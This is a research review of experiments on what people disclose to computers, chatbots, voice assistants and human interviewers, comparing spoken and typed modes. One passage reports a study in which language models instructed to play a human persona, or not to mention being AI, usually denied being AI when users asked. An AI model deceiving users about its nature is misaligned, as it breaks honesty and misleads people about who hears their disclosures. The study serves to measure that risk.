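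People's answers to the human and the faceless computer differed on ten questions, and they generally disclosed more to the computer. Stock and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people disclose less when a machine has a human face. The faceless computer spoke with a real person's voice, yet people still disclosed more to it than to that person face to face, so a human voice alone did not eliminate the computer's advantage. But people answer audio-CASI silently, so those using the computer avoided speaking their answers as well as being seen.

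Other experiments suggest the same thing. Weisband and Kiesler describe one by Sproull and colleagues in which people revealed less to a talking face on a screen than to a counsellor who communicated in text, though either the face or the voice could have caused the difference. Weisband and Kiesler also mention an unpublished study in which a small picture of the interviewer did not inhibit people the way the interviewer's presence did.

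Pickard, Roster and Chen (2016) compared human interviewers with avatars and, according to Lucas and colleagues, found that people were more comfortable disclosing to an automated virtual interviewer than to a human one. A 2020 follow-up by Pickard and Roster came closer to measuring actual disclosure rather than comfort. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, an overview of research on conversational interfaces, reports that people in the follow-up were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated interviewer or a human.

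The 2023 experiment by Stock and colleagues seems to contradict this. They randomly assigned 178 people, mostly under 35 and from German-speaking countries and northern Italy, to a text chatbot shown with a stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot, or no picture. All three versions asked the same questions. When asked what they were most scared of, people wrote longer and more revealing answers to the version with the woman's photo than to the other two.

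That was the only open question on which the pictures made a significant difference. They made none on the other three, which asked about time with friends and family, dislikes about one's own looks, and reasons for loving someone. Four questions, two measures and three pairs of pictures give 24 comparisons, and about one should look significant by chance. Longer answers also tend to include more of what the depth scale counts, such as concrete details, so the differences in length and depth are not independent findings. More people skipped or dodged a question with the robot (15%) than with the woman (10%), but the numbers are small, ten people and six.

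Even if the result is real, it is compatible with the SimSensei experiment. Gratch and colleagues kept the same face and changed who people thought was listening, whereas Stock and colleagues changed the picture on something presented as a chatbot throughout. Participants rated the photo only 3.25 out of 5 for human-likeness, so few can have thought that the woman was there. A friendly picture might make it easier to open up because no person is behind it.

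Answers to one of the closed questions support the more worrying view of faces. People whose chatbot had the woman's picture reported offering their seat to a stranger more often than people whose chatbot had no picture. People were assigned to the chatbots at random, so the two groups were probably about equally courteous, and some people may have been trying to look good in front of a human face. The same picture could have encouraged people both to describe their fears and to exaggerate their manners.

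### Whether confiding in a machine helps

None of these experiments shows whether a machine's lack of sympathy matters to people who want support. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) approached that question in an online chat experiment with 98 participants. *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article about the companion app Replika, summarises their findings. Participants who believed they had confided in a chatbot gained as much emotionally, socially and psychologically as those who believed they had confided in a person. Talking about feelings brought more benefit than talking about facts.

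With about 49 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. It makes a large disadvantage for the chatbot unlikely, but it could have missed a moderate one. It also measured what happened after people disclosed, not how much they chose to disclose. Ho's (2018) dissertation reports that disclosure behaviour and future well-being did depend on whether the partner was a machine or a human.

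The experiment still weakens one argument against machine listeners. If people feel better after telling a chatbot about their troubles, they have a reason to do it again, whether or not the chatbot understands them. But people who have never tried it may expect no comfort and keep quiet.

### Whether the advantage persists with language models

The machines in these experiments were much simpler than current chatbots. The computer forms and the chatbot with the pictures asked fixed questions, and SimSensei chose its lines from a prepared library. None of the experiments compared a language model with a human interviewer, so they can't show whether the machine's advantage persists in 2026. They suggest which features of a language model might strengthen or weaken that advantage.

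Memory could weaken the effect of telling a machine rather than a person, because it is hard to imagine that one's answers have disappeared into the machine when it quotes them back a week later. Cox links precise recall of earlier remarks to privacy concerns and possibly to a stronger feeling of being judged. In Cox's recent research, people who used a chatbot with no memory between sessions said they did not feel judged, and one compared it to writing a journal with helpful prompts.

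Disclosure also depends on people's beliefs about technology. Cox cites a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Kim in which people who considered machines more secure and trustworthy than humans were more likely to give a machine personal information. If that belief weakens as people hear about leaks and training data, machines' advantage over people in eliciting disclosure could shrink, much as it did between the 1970s and the 1990s.

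People may expect more benefit from confiding in a language model than in a form, because the model can give a relevant and apparently sympathetic reply. Some developers also have the machine talk about feelings of its own. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports mixed evidence on this approach: one chatbot that disclosed things about itself led users to share deeper thoughts over time, but another failed to create intimacy even with deep disclosures.

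These changes could increase some disclosures and reduce others. People might tell a language model that remembers and responds well more about loneliness than they told an old computer form, and less about shoplifting. To find out, researchers would need to ask people the same sensitive questions through a language model and a human interviewer. They would also need to tell some participants that the model is automated and others that a human operates it.

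### How a lifelike voice could change the belief

In the SimSensei experiment, telling people that the interviewer was a computer made them less afraid of judgement. A lifelike voice could therefore make users more guarded if they suspect or believe that it belongs to a person. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a telephone line there may be no label or screen to show callers that they are talking to software.

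Most users of an app such as ChatGPT know that they are talking to an AI, but a voice may affect them anyway. Gausen and colleagues review research in which synthetic speech gave people a stronger impression of a person than text did, even when they knew that the speaker was artificial. But in 2014, people felt less judged by SimSensei when they believed it was automated, even though it had a voice, a face and sympathetic phrases. Today's voices are far more convincing, so believing that the interviewer is a machine may have less effect now.

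A rough calculation suggests that occasional doubts about whether the listener is a machine would have a small effect on average. Suppose that believing in a human listener raises fear of judgement by 0.4 standard deviations, as it did with SimSensei, and that a lifelike voice leads one user in five to believe that a person is listening. Average fear would then rise by only 0.08 standard deviations, although it would rise by 0.4 among the users who were fooled. An experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to detect the average rise reliably.

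Users who are unsure whether they are talking to a person or a machine can ask. Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models answer truthfully. They asked six models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", in text, and also asked two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, in speech. They combined each version with 35 sets of background instructions and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 tests per model in text. In speech, they repeated these tests with six synthetic voices, for a total of 42,000 per model.

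When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most of the models almost always said they were AI, although EVI did so much less often. Telling the models they were a 20-year-old woman called Jane could cut the rate at which most of them said this in text from almost 100% to under 50%. When the instructions forbade any mention of being AI, every model's rate in text fell below 1.5%. Adding a rule that the model must always identify itself when asked left the rate under 25%.

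Speech did not make the models consistently more or less truthful. GPT-4o identified itself as AI more often in speech than in text, while EVI showed no steady pattern. Two models are too few to generalize about the effect of voice, and both may have changed since the paper appeared in March 2026. Each conversation also contained only one question, always in English, whereas a real user might ask after half an hour of friendly talk.

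Gausen and colleagues worry that people who don't realise they are talking to an AI will unwisely share sensitive information. The SimSensei result suggests instead that people hold back when they believe a human is listening. Both could be right, but about different kinds of information. For example, a caller who thinks "Jane" is a real person might hide a drinking problem out of embarrassment, yet readily give her a home address they would hesitate to give a machine.

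## Spoken and written questionnaires compared

Fixed questionnaires allow the simplest comparison of voice with text because everyone gets the same questions. The larger experiments found that people give less flattering answers in text than by voice. A smaller, more recent one found the reverse for behaviour that people are proud of. These experiments change both how questions are asked and how they are answered, so they don't show whether hearing the questions or speaking the answers causes the difference.

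### Phone calls and text messages

*Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* (Schober, Conrad and colleagues, 2015) compared voice with text for both human and automated interviewers. In spring 2012, the researchers recruited iPhone users online, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to a phone or text interview, conducted by either a professional interviewer or an automated system. The automated caller played questions recorded by a human interviewer and used speech recognition to process the answers. All four versions had the same 32 questions, and 634 people completed both the interview and a follow-up questionnaire.

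For fifteen of the questions, some answers were more respectable than others. These questions covered matters such as sexual partners, marijuana use and how often people read a newspaper. The researchers defined the most undesirable answers to each one. For numerical questions, such as drinks per week, these were the highest tenth of answers, and for multiple-choice questions they were the most extreme option, such as exercising less than one day a week.

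People gave more of these answers by text than by voice (F = 7.87), and more to automated systems than to human interviewers (F = 7.46). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. In a sample of this size, a value above about 3.9 is significant at the 5% level. Each difference is about 0.22 standard deviations, close to the 0.20 advantage of the older computer forms over paper ones.

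Some questions showed large gaps. By text, 46.4% of people said they had smoked more than 100 cigarettes in their lives, compared with 36.6% by voice. By text, 25.4% said they exercised less than once a week, compared with 12.9% by voice. With about 315 people in each mode, the 95% confidence intervals for these gaps are wide, roughly 2 to 17 percentage points for smoking and 6 to 19 for exercise. For comparison, Pew Research Center (2015) randomly assigned 3,003 people to answer 60 ordinary survey questions by phone or on the web and found a mean difference of 5.5 points.

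Text also drew reliably more undesirable answers about sexual partners and television. Automation reliably affected answers about drinking, religious attendance and newspaper reading. Few of these answers are sensitive, since hardly anyone would be harmed if others learned that they never read a newspaper. The result is better evidence about people's wish to look good than about their willingness to reveal secrets, although the answers about sexual partners are relevant to both.

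An experiment in Nepal found a similar pattern with questions about alcohol and drugs. *Building the Evidence Base for Remote Data Collection*, a review of survey methods for poorer countries, reports that people were more likely to disclose things such as having smoked marijuana by text message than to a telephone interviewer. Their answers to factual questions, such as age and marital status, did not differ between the two methods. The review counts the text messages as self-administered, so people who answered by text had no interviewer as well as no voice to respond to.

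The comparison in the iPhone experiment most relevant to voiced AI is between the automated caller and the automated texter. Schober and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of text on disclosure differed between human and automated interviewers (interaction not significant, F = 1.45). But the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least about 0.44 standard deviations, twice the size of the effect of text itself. Text may therefore have increased disclosure considerably less, or considerably more, when a machine asked the questions.

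### Candour or careful recall

People who answered by text also took more care. They gave fewer rounded numbers (F = 41.25) and were less likely to choose the same option repeatedly in a series of opinion questions. Text messages were typically 15.8 seconds apart, compared with 4 seconds between turns on the phone.

The extra time could also explain the undesirable answers. Someone asked on the phone how often they exercise might say "twice a week" straight away. With 15 seconds to think, the same person might remember that they haven't exercised for a month and give a less flattering answer, even though they feel no less embarrassed.

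Careful recall is less likely to explain the effect of automation. People gave more undesirable answers to automated interviewers than to human ones, but there was no significant difference in rounding (F = 0.55). Automation apparently made people more willing to look bad without making them answer more carefully. The effect of text could come from both greater willingness to look bad and more careful recall.

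Differences in who took part are unlikely to explain the results. Of the people invited, 58% completed an interview by text and 45% by voice. If the additional text participants had more bad habits, people would seem more candid by text even if the format had no effect. If everyone willing to do a voice interview would also have done one by text, these additional people would make up about 23% of the text group. About 79% of them would need to have been smokers to account for the whole gap in reported smoking, compared with 37% of the voice respondents.

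Speech recognition errors did not produce the result either. The automated caller recorded 95.6% of answers correctly, and the pattern stayed the same when the researchers used human annotations of the calls instead. The errors could still be awkward. *Interacting with Interviewers in Voice and Text Interviews on Smartphones* (Schober, Conrad and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the system asked how many male sexual partners a respondent had had and mistook "none" for "9". The respondent had to correct it and answer the question again.

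### What single-character answers leave out

The researchers told people in the text groups to reply with Y or N, a letter for a multiple-choice option, or a number, so they never had to word an answer. A texted "d" for "less than once a week" means little to anyone who hasn't seen the question. A person on the phone has to say the answer aloud, perhaps within earshot of someone else.

The experiment therefore compares speaking with entering a code. Someone who confides in a text chatbot has to write a sentence like "I drink most evenings" and see it before sending it. That could be harder than texting a letter, so the advantage of text might shrink or disappear in a typed conversation. The question about sexual partners is a partial exception, because texters entered the same number they would have said on the phone. They still gave more undesirable answers than the people who spoke, so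 coded letters can't explain the whole difference.

Single-character answers also left no room for volunteered information. Schober and colleagues (2019) give the example of a person who was asked by phone how many films they had watched in the past month. Before giving a number, the person mentioned having children and taking them to the cinema on Tuesdays, when tickets are cheaper. The disclosure score did not count such remarks. Across 619 interviews, people on the phone added more commentary than people who texted, so the voice groups may have volunteered more information even though they admitted less when asked directly.

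People said less of this kind to the automated caller than to human interviewers. The automated caller could only move on to its next scripted question, whereas a language model can ask about a passing remark. In this respect, a modern voiced AI is more like the human interviewers of 2012 than like the automated system.

People say much more in response to open-ended questions when they speak than when they type. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), language models interviewed people in Germany about migration policy, either by voice or by typed chat. Both versions followed the same interview guide but could ask their own follow-up questions. The median participant said 556 words in the voice interviews and typed 222 in the chats. At those lengths, speakers who disclosed only about 40% as much per word as typists would still disclose as much in total. The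 researchers did not measure disclosure, and the two versions used different models, so the experiment shows only how much more opportunity to disclose a spoken interview can give.

In the same study, drop-out was concentrated among people who had to use voice, and 56% of voice users reported no difficulty giving answers, compared with 79% of text users. Most people who could choose picked text, but those who chose voice were especially keen on the AI interview.

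Letting people choose how to respond may also improve their answers. *Respondent Mode Choice in a Smartphone Survey, United States, 2012* (Conrad and Schober, 2020) describes a companion to the iPhone experiment in which 626 people chose how to do the interview. They rounded their answers less and were more satisfied than people who had no choice. Users of commercial AI systems can usually choose too, so an experiment that makes reluctant people speak may underestimate how well voice works for the people who use it.

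### Checking answers against records

Schober and colleagues treated undesirable answers as more honest but could not check them. In an earlier experiment, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) compared university graduates' answers with the university's records (*Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*). The questions covered failures such as bad grades, academic probation and dropped classes, as well as things people might boast about, including honours and donations to the university (Kreuter, 2019, *Sensitive Questions & Survey Mode*).

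An interviewer contacted the graduates by phone, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to answer a human interviewer, an IVR system or a web questionnaire. The survey was completed by 320 people with an interviewer, 320 by IVR and 363 on the web. Graduates reported more sensitive information on the web than to a human interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. IVR fell between the two on both measures.

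This order suggests that the person and the voice each made a difference. Switching from a human interviewer to IVR removes the person but keeps a voice, and switching from IVR to the web removes the voice too. IVR's intermediate result doesn't by itself prove that both steps matter, but the iPhone experiment also found separate effects of automation and text.

People admitted more failures on the web, and their answers matched the records more closely. If the additional admissions had come from misremembering or clicking the wrong box, accuracy would have fallen. The rise in accuracy supports the assumption that more admissions mean more honesty, at least for failures of this kind.

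Records also let researchers identify who had something to hide. Kreuter and colleagues found that a person's actual history affected whether they considered a question sensitive. A graduate who never failed a class can truthfully say so in any mode, and including such graduates makes the mode's effect look smaller. Suppose one graduate in five has failed a class, and the web raises the share of them who admit it from 50% to 70%. Among all graduates, admissions rise only from 10% to 14%. Without records, a researcher sees only the four-point difference and may conclude that the mode hardly matters.

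A survey mode that makes people more honest can still give misleading results if the people who drop out differ from those who stay. *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* (2011) examined an alumni survey with the same three modes and found that many errors arose when people had to switch from the initial phone call to IVR or the web. For some questions, these errors cancelled out the benefit of more honest answers.

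Suppose, for example, that 30% of graduates have failed a class and 75% of them admit it to an interviewer, so the survey finds a failure rate of 22.5%. On the web, 90% of those who failed would admit it, but some of them quit when they are switched to the web, leaving a group in which only 25% have failed a class. The web survey therefore also finds 22.5%. Comparing the two results would show no difference between the modes, even though the web made people more candid.

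The test is a limited guide to what people tell an AI. The university already had the transcripts, so graduates who remembered this had little reason to lie. An old failing grade is also less sensitive than a crime or an affair. People might respond differently to a voice when the secret is worse and nobody can check it.

### When voice produces less flattering answers

People do not always answer more candidly in text than by voice. In the health experiment by Grau and colleagues, voice reduced flattering answers about good habits but made no significant difference to answers about bad ones. Participants were randomly assigned, so the two groups probably had similar habits, and those who typed had probably exaggerated their good ones.

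The iPhone experiment had found the opposite for at least one good habit: people were about twice as likely to admit by text that they hardly exercised. The conflict may be due to differences in the questions or the software, or to chance, since Grau and colleagues had only 155 participants. But extra time to think could also have led to both results, because it can help people remember correctly or work out which answer sounds best. Schober and colleagues had suggested that people might use the delay between text messages to prepare evasive answers.

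If text makes people admit more vices but also exaggerate their virtues more, a survey's overall result will depend on its mix of questions. Suppose that text raises admissions by five percentage points on every question about a vice, and exaggeration by five points on every question about a virtue. People will then seem more candid in text if the survey has ten questions about vices and five about virtues, and more candid by voice if those numbers are reversed. Researchers therefore need to report results for the two kinds of question separately.

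Grau and colleagues also examined why voice might change people's answers. Their analysis suggests that people felt less in control when they spoke, which could indirectly have led them to report more undesirable behaviour. Guilt did not appear to play a part. The evidence about control is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers randomly assigned people to speak or type, but not to feel more or less in control. People with many bad habits might feel less in control for other reasons. The pattern also seemed to differ between men and women, but a sample of 155 is too small to settle that.

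*Mic Drop or Data Flop* (2025), a paper on AI voice interviewers, cites 2024 research by Galasso and colleagues as a sign that some people may be more forthcoming by voice than in web forms. If only some people react this way, the average difference between the two modes could be small even though the mode matters a good deal for those people.

Neither Grau and colleagues nor Schober and colleagues could compare answers with the truth. People claimed less good behaviour when they answered by voice, and those answers are probably more honest, but people who answer quickly may also forget some of the healthy things they do. Until someone repeats the health experiment with step counts or gym records, the safest conclusion is that people admit some embarrassing things more readily by text, but may not be more modest about their good habits.

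### Asking a voice assistant about health

People also reveal things about themselves when they ask for information. Asking an assistant about the symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease, for example, suggests that the person or someone close to them may have one. In *Hey Google, can I ask you something in private*, Cho (2019) had people ask Google Assistant for health information by voice or text, on a phone or a smart home device. Becker's Hospital Review's *Virtual assistants can be more human like depending on the question asked* reports that the participants were 53 college students. The less sensitive questions were about topics such as allergies and flu, and the more sensitive ones were about sexual advice and sexually transmitted diseases.

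Voice gave people a stronger sense of social presence than text, but only when they asked less sensitive questions. Among people with few privacy concerns, this stronger sense was also associated with a more favourable attitude to the assistant, again only for less sensitive questions. Attitudes did not differ significantly between phone and smart home device users.

These results describe how people felt about the assistant, not how much they told it. The experiment set how sensitive the questions were, so it can't show whether voice would make someone more or less willing to raise a sexual problem. A person might find a voice warm and still type the question because a roommate is nearby.

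Cho's findings cast some doubt on the argument that people disclose more to a voice because it makes the machine feel like a companion. When the topic was sensitive, that feeling was not measurably stronger with voice than with text. But 53 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and an assistant from 2019 that looked up answers was a poor companion by current standards.

Comfort is an equally indirect measure. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes surveys in which an AI interviewer asked people by phone about topics such as personal finances, crime and violence. Most said afterwards that they were at least as comfortable discussing these with the AI as with a human, but few said they were more comfortable with the AI (nobody in the first survey and six people in the second). Respondents compared the AI with a person, not with text, and people who feel comfortable may still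 leave things out.

### The studies side by side

The studies below measured different things, so the results in the last column are not directly comparable.

| Study | Sample | System | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schober and colleagues | 634 iPhone users in the US, 2012 | Human or automated interviewer, by phone or text message | Most undesirable answers to 15 questions | More by text than by voice, and more with automation |
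| Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau | 1,003 university graduates | Human telephone interviewer, IVR or web | Sensitive reports, checked against university records | More, and more accurate, on the web than with an interviewer; IVR in between |
| Nepal experiment, in *Building the Evidence Base for Remote Data Collection* | People in Nepal | Text messages or human telephone interviewer | Reports of drinking and marijuana use | More by text |
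| Grau and colleagues | 155 people | Voice or text interface | Reported health behaviours | Fewer flattering answers by voice on desirable behaviours; no significant difference on undesirable ones |
| Cho | 53 college students | Google Assistant by voice or text | Social presence and attitudes | Stronger presence by voice for less sensitive questions only; disclosure not measured |
| Wuttke and colleagues | 571 people in Germany, 2025 | Language-model interviewer by voice or chat | Number of words | About twice as many by voice on average; disclosure not measured |

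## The user's speech and the machine's voice, taken separately

Most of the questionnaire experiments changed the user's speech and the machine's voice together. Other researchers have changed only one of them to find out which affects disclosure. The answer matters in practice because developers choose how an AI sounds, while users can usually choose whether to speak or type.

### When only the machine speaks

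In audio-CASI, a computer reads the questions aloud and the respondent answers silently. Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, used it to test the effect of a machine's voice. They surveyed 339 adults aged 18 to 45 in Cook County, Illinois. Some people answered a human interviewer, who read the questions from a laptop and typed in the answers. Others read the same questions on the laptop and keyed in their own answers. The rest did the same while listening through earphones to a recording of a female interviewer reading each question. When people used the laptop themselves, the interviewer stayed nearby but was told not to look at the screen.

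| What people reported | Interviewer asks | Laptop shows text | Laptop shows text and speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used marijuana | 44.8% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| Ever used cocaine | 11.3% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Oral sex in the past five years | 51.5% | 64.6% | 75.3% |
| Anal sex in the past five years | 4.8% | 9.8% | 20.2% |
| Average number of sexual partners, lifetime | 5.51 | 5.75 | 7.05 |

People reported more sensitive behavior when they answered on a laptop themselves than when an interviewer questioned them, though hardly any more cocaine use. Reports rose again when the laptop also spoke. For cocaine, anal sex and sexual partners, adding the voice made a bigger difference than removing the interviewer. But the groups were small, and the voice's effect on reported marijuana use was about eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −5 to 22. Only three of the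 11 measures were significantly higher with the speaking laptop than with the silent one: anal sex, sexual partners over five years, and sexual partners over a lifetime.

The two laptop groups also differed in ways other than the voice. Playing sound required faster laptops, which the researchers gave to eight interviewers who at first conducted only audio interviews. Some of the difference in results could therefore be due to the interviewers. The audio group was also better educated, but adjusting for education did not change the conclusions.

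The figures for sexual partners suggest that the voice did not simply make people more candid. Men tend to overstate their number of partners, so greater honesty should lower their totals. Men using the silent laptop reported about 10% fewer lifetime partners than men who answered an interviewer, but men using the laptop with a voice reported about as many as the interviewed men. With only about 40 men in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

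Tourangeau and Smith suggested that hearing the questions made them easier to understand. Someone who reads poorly may misunderstand a written question about drug use and answer no. If they are right, the voice helped by making reading less necessary, and there is little reason to expect someone who reads well to disclose more to a talking chatbot than to a text one.

Turner, Ku and colleagues found much larger differences among 1,690 respondents in the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males in the United States. They randomly assigned the boys to audio-CASI or a traditional questionnaire they filled in themselves. Estimates of sex between males, injection drug use and sexual contact with people who injected drugs were at least three times as high with audio-CASI. Neither group had an interviewer asking the questions, but audio-CASI added a computer and a voice, so either could have caused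 the increase.

These behaviours are also rare, so a few mistakes could greatly distort the estimates. If 1% of boys admitted to a behaviour on the traditional questionnaire, and 2% of those using audio-CASI pressed the wrong key, the estimate would almost triple without any boy being more honest. More honest answers may still explain much of the increase.

Audio-CASI became very popular in the following years. *Does Voice Matter*, a paper on automated telephone interviews, reports that later research suggested most of the benefit comes from letting people answer without an interviewer. The audio may add only a little, although the teenage boys appear to be an exception.

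*Taking the Audio Out of Audio-CASI* reports that most respondents made limited use of the sound, and offers this as a reason it brought only modest gains. In a trial run of the National Survey of Family Growth, a large American survey, researchers randomly assigned 299 people to audio-CASI and 312 to the same kind of questionnaire without sound. They also examined keystrokes and timings, including data from the main survey of more than 12,000 people in 2002 and 2003.

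An average across everyone could therefore hide a larger effect on the people who listen. Suppose that hearing a question raises the admission rate from 40% to 50%, but only one person in five listens. The overall rate then rises to 42%, and researchers would need more than 9,000 people in each group to detect the increase reliably.

Audio-CASI is also a poor imitation of conversation, because its voice only repeats the on-screen text and never responds to an answer. Given these experiments, hearing a voice probably doesn't greatly change what most adults admit, but the experiments don't show what effect a responsive voice might have.

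### When there is no text to fall back on

A smart speaker may have no screen, so the user has to understand and remember everything it says. Tourangeau and Smith warned that questions presented only by voice could be hard to follow, because listeners can't control the pace.

In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues report two preregistered experiments, with 343 and 594 participants, on how people respond when a system asks for permission to use their data. People were less likely to accept spoken requests. The researchers think this points to cognitive problems with such requests.

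Giving an app permission to access contacts or location differs from confiding in someone, but it can expose just as much. A spoken request might lead people to share less because they refuse what they haven't fully understood. Incomplete understanding could also lead them to agree, although refusal was more common here.

### Natural and artificial voices

The quality of the voice may matter more than its presence. In a telephone experiment published in 2003, researchers asked 100 people for personal information through a text-based system, a recorded human voice or a synthetic voice. People disclosed significantly less to the synthetic voice than to the recorded voice or the text system, and felt less comfortable with it. Women reacted more strongly than men to the difference between recorded and synthetic speech. Matching the voice's gender to the participant's made no difference.

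With about 33 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.7 standard deviations. Recorded speech could therefore have been moderately better or worse than text without the researchers noticing. The experiment may also have overstated the synthetic voice's disadvantage, because small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

Synthetic voices in 2003 were much flatter than current ones, and flat delivery makes a speaker seem less human. *Trusting in Machines* describes experiments by Schroeder and Epley (2016) in which actors read statements aloud. Listeners were more likely to think a person had written the words when the actors read with thought and feeling than when they read as if the words meant nothing. Variation in intonation helped explain the difference.

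In this respect, the lifelike voices of 2026 are probably closer to the recorded voice of 2003 than to the synthetic one, so the disadvantage found then may have largely disappeared. It could persist if people were reacting to the idea of talking to a machine rather than to its sound, but they disclosed more to the text-based system, which they also knew was automated.

However, people do not necessarily disclose as much to a natural voice as they do by text. The automated caller in the iPhone experiment played recordings of a real interviewer, and people still gave fewer undesirable answers by phone than by text. It is also unclear whether making a voice more human increases trust. In a 2014 driving simulator experiment, also described in *Trusting in Machines*, passengers trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a human voice. But the researchers changed all three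 together, so the voice may have contributed little.

### A voice that seems to listen

A voice can also encourage people by sounding attentive. *Alexa as an Active Listener* (Cho, Motalebi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 40 people at an American university. Each person sat alone with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and answered four questions aloud, two about managing time and goals and two about personal choices and relationships. For half of them, Alexa occasionally said things like "hm", "go on" and "I see".

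Alexa's program produced these signals at preset times, after pauses of 7 to 50 seconds, and at a lower volume to avoid interrupting. It did not process what anyone said. The researchers had tried to make the signals respond to the content, but processing delays made this impractical, and they also wanted to avoid processing private remarks.

People rated Alexa higher as an active listener when it gave the signals (3.91 against 2.56 on a ten-point scale), but they did not talk significantly longer or use significantly more words. They also found Alexa more irritating (3.70 against 2.25). One participant said an unexpected "okay" was "kinda jarring" because it made them think they had triggered something.

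The evidence on emotional disclosure is weak. Negative words made up 0.70% of what people said with the signals and 0.40% without them, a difference of about two words in an average conversation of 672 words and almost six minutes. This was the only significant difference among four measures of disclosure (p = 0.03), so it could easily be due to chance.

The paper also reports that the signals led people to use more positive words, but the direct comparison was not significant (p = 0.26). The claim rests on an indirect link. The signals made Alexa seem a better listener, and people who rated it a better listener used more positive words. The researchers randomly assigned the signals but not people's opinion of Alexa, so cheerful people may both rate Alexa generously and use more positive words, even if feeling heard has no effect on what they say.

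With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed any effect smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. It shows that mistimed signals can annoy people, but it can't rule out a substantial effect on disclosure. Current systems such as GPT‑Live process the user's speech while responding, so their "mhmm" could be better timed and might encourage people to keep talking. Researchers could test this by turning the signals on and off in the same model.

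### When the user speaks or types

*Trusting in Machines* provides the clearest test of the effects of the user's speech and the machine's voice. The researchers approached 304 people, average age 23, on a busy street corner outside a university near Silicon Valley. Each person used Cleverbot, a chatbot app built for entertainment, on an iPhone. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either speak or type, and to get Cleverbot's answers either by voice or in text.

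The conversations were not very personal. The researchers gave people four questions to ask Cleverbot, including "Tell me a joke" and "Are you my friend?", and discouraged them from asking others so that its replies would be reasonably consistent. The researchers then said they were trying to develop Cleverbot into a personal assistant, and people ticked which of 12 items they would let it have. Seven were phone applications or functions, such as contacts, photos and location, and five were personal details, including home address and credit card number.

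People who had spoken agreed to share 6.45 items on average, compared with 5.53 for those who had typed (p = 0.009). The difference of 0.92 items is about 0.3 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.6 items). Cleverbot's voice made almost no difference (p = 0.91), and the effect of speaking did not change significantly when Cleverbot spoke back. Cleverbot's voice probably did not change the total by more than about 0.7 items in either direction. Because these ranges overlap, the experiment suggests, but does not prove, that the user's speech matters more than the machine's voice.

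The result for the machine's voice may not apply to current AI. The researchers expected a voice to make Cleverbot seem more human and therefore more trustworthy, but people found it no more human when it spoke than when it wrote. The standard iPhone voice or Cleverbot's odd conversation may not have been convincing enough to have that effect. A voice that makes the machine seem more human could still affect what people share.

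The result for the user's speech is also hard to interpret, because people only reported what they would be willing to disclose. They were also judging a product they might use, and were told in the survey why the product would need each item. Those who had spoken to Cleverbot may have found a hands-free assistant more useful, and so more worth the loss of privacy. The researchers acknowledge that convenience could have influenced the answers.

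Speakers and typists did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted Cleverbot with private information. People who trusted it more did tick more items (a correlation of 0.62), so if speaking increased trust, we would expect both measures to differ between the groups. Only the number of items did. Either speaking makes people more willing to share without making them more trusting, or the difference in the number of items is partly chance.

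In a German smartphone survey from November 2021, 1,001 people spoke or typed answers to written, open questions about contentious subjects, such as the deportation of refugees who had committed crimes. Spoken answers contained more words and covered more topics than typed ones, but their emotional tone did not differ significantly. Because people were giving political opinions, the survey is better evidence about how much they say than about whether they reveal secrets.

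About 51% of people assigned to record their answers quit before reaching the questions, compared with 24% of those assigned to type. Among those who stayed, about a third of the people assigned to speak skipped any given question, while almost everyone assigned to type answered. Overall, roughly 32% of those assigned to speak answered any given question, compared with 75% of those assigned to type. A spoken answer would have to reveal about 2.4 times as much as a typed one to make up for the lower response rate. The gap should be smaller among people who choose to speak.

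### Why speaking might change what people reveal

Researchers have suggested several causes for the difference between speaking and typing. None of them explains all the results.

*Trusting in Machines* cites 18 experiments by Klesse, Levav and Goukens (2015) to explain why speaking might make people share more. In choices that required self-control, such as between an apple and candy, people tended to pick the more indulgent option more often when they said their choice aloud than when they clicked, pointed or wrote. This may be because speaking makes people rely more on intuition.

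Results from the Stroop task also suggest that automatic responses are harder to suppress in speech. People see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "blue" in green ink, and must identify the ink colour. The word interferes more when they answer aloud than when they press a key.

But Klesse and colleagues' participants made their choices by speaking, whereas Cleverbot's users ticked boxes after they had finished talking, so any loss of self-control would have had to outlast the conversation to affect their answers. Weaker self-control also might not increase disclosure. Someone desperate to complain about a divorce needs self-control to keep quiet, but if a survey asks about shoplifting, the automatic response may be to deny it. Speaking could therefore make people complain more and confess less, which would fit both the Cleverbot and iPhone results.

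*Trusting in Machines* also suggests that talking makes people feel more in control, and so less suspicious. But in the health experiment by Grau and colleagues, people appeared to feel less in control when they used voice.

Speaking may feel less anonymous than typing, because a voice can identify someone, and this may make people more cautious. The effect should be strongest for secrets they don't want linked to their name, such as a crime, and weaker for a name or home address, which identifies them anyway. Reduced anonymity can't explain why people who spoke to Cleverbot were willing to share more, and it would not affect audio-CASI, because respondents never speak.

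But talking to a machine doesn't always make people feel identifiable. One Alexa user told Cho and colleagues that "it's anonymous, it's like you can talk to it more." The alumni survey found more disclosure on the web than by IVR, even though the researchers could match everyone's answers to university records. If respondents realised this, a difference in anonymity probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

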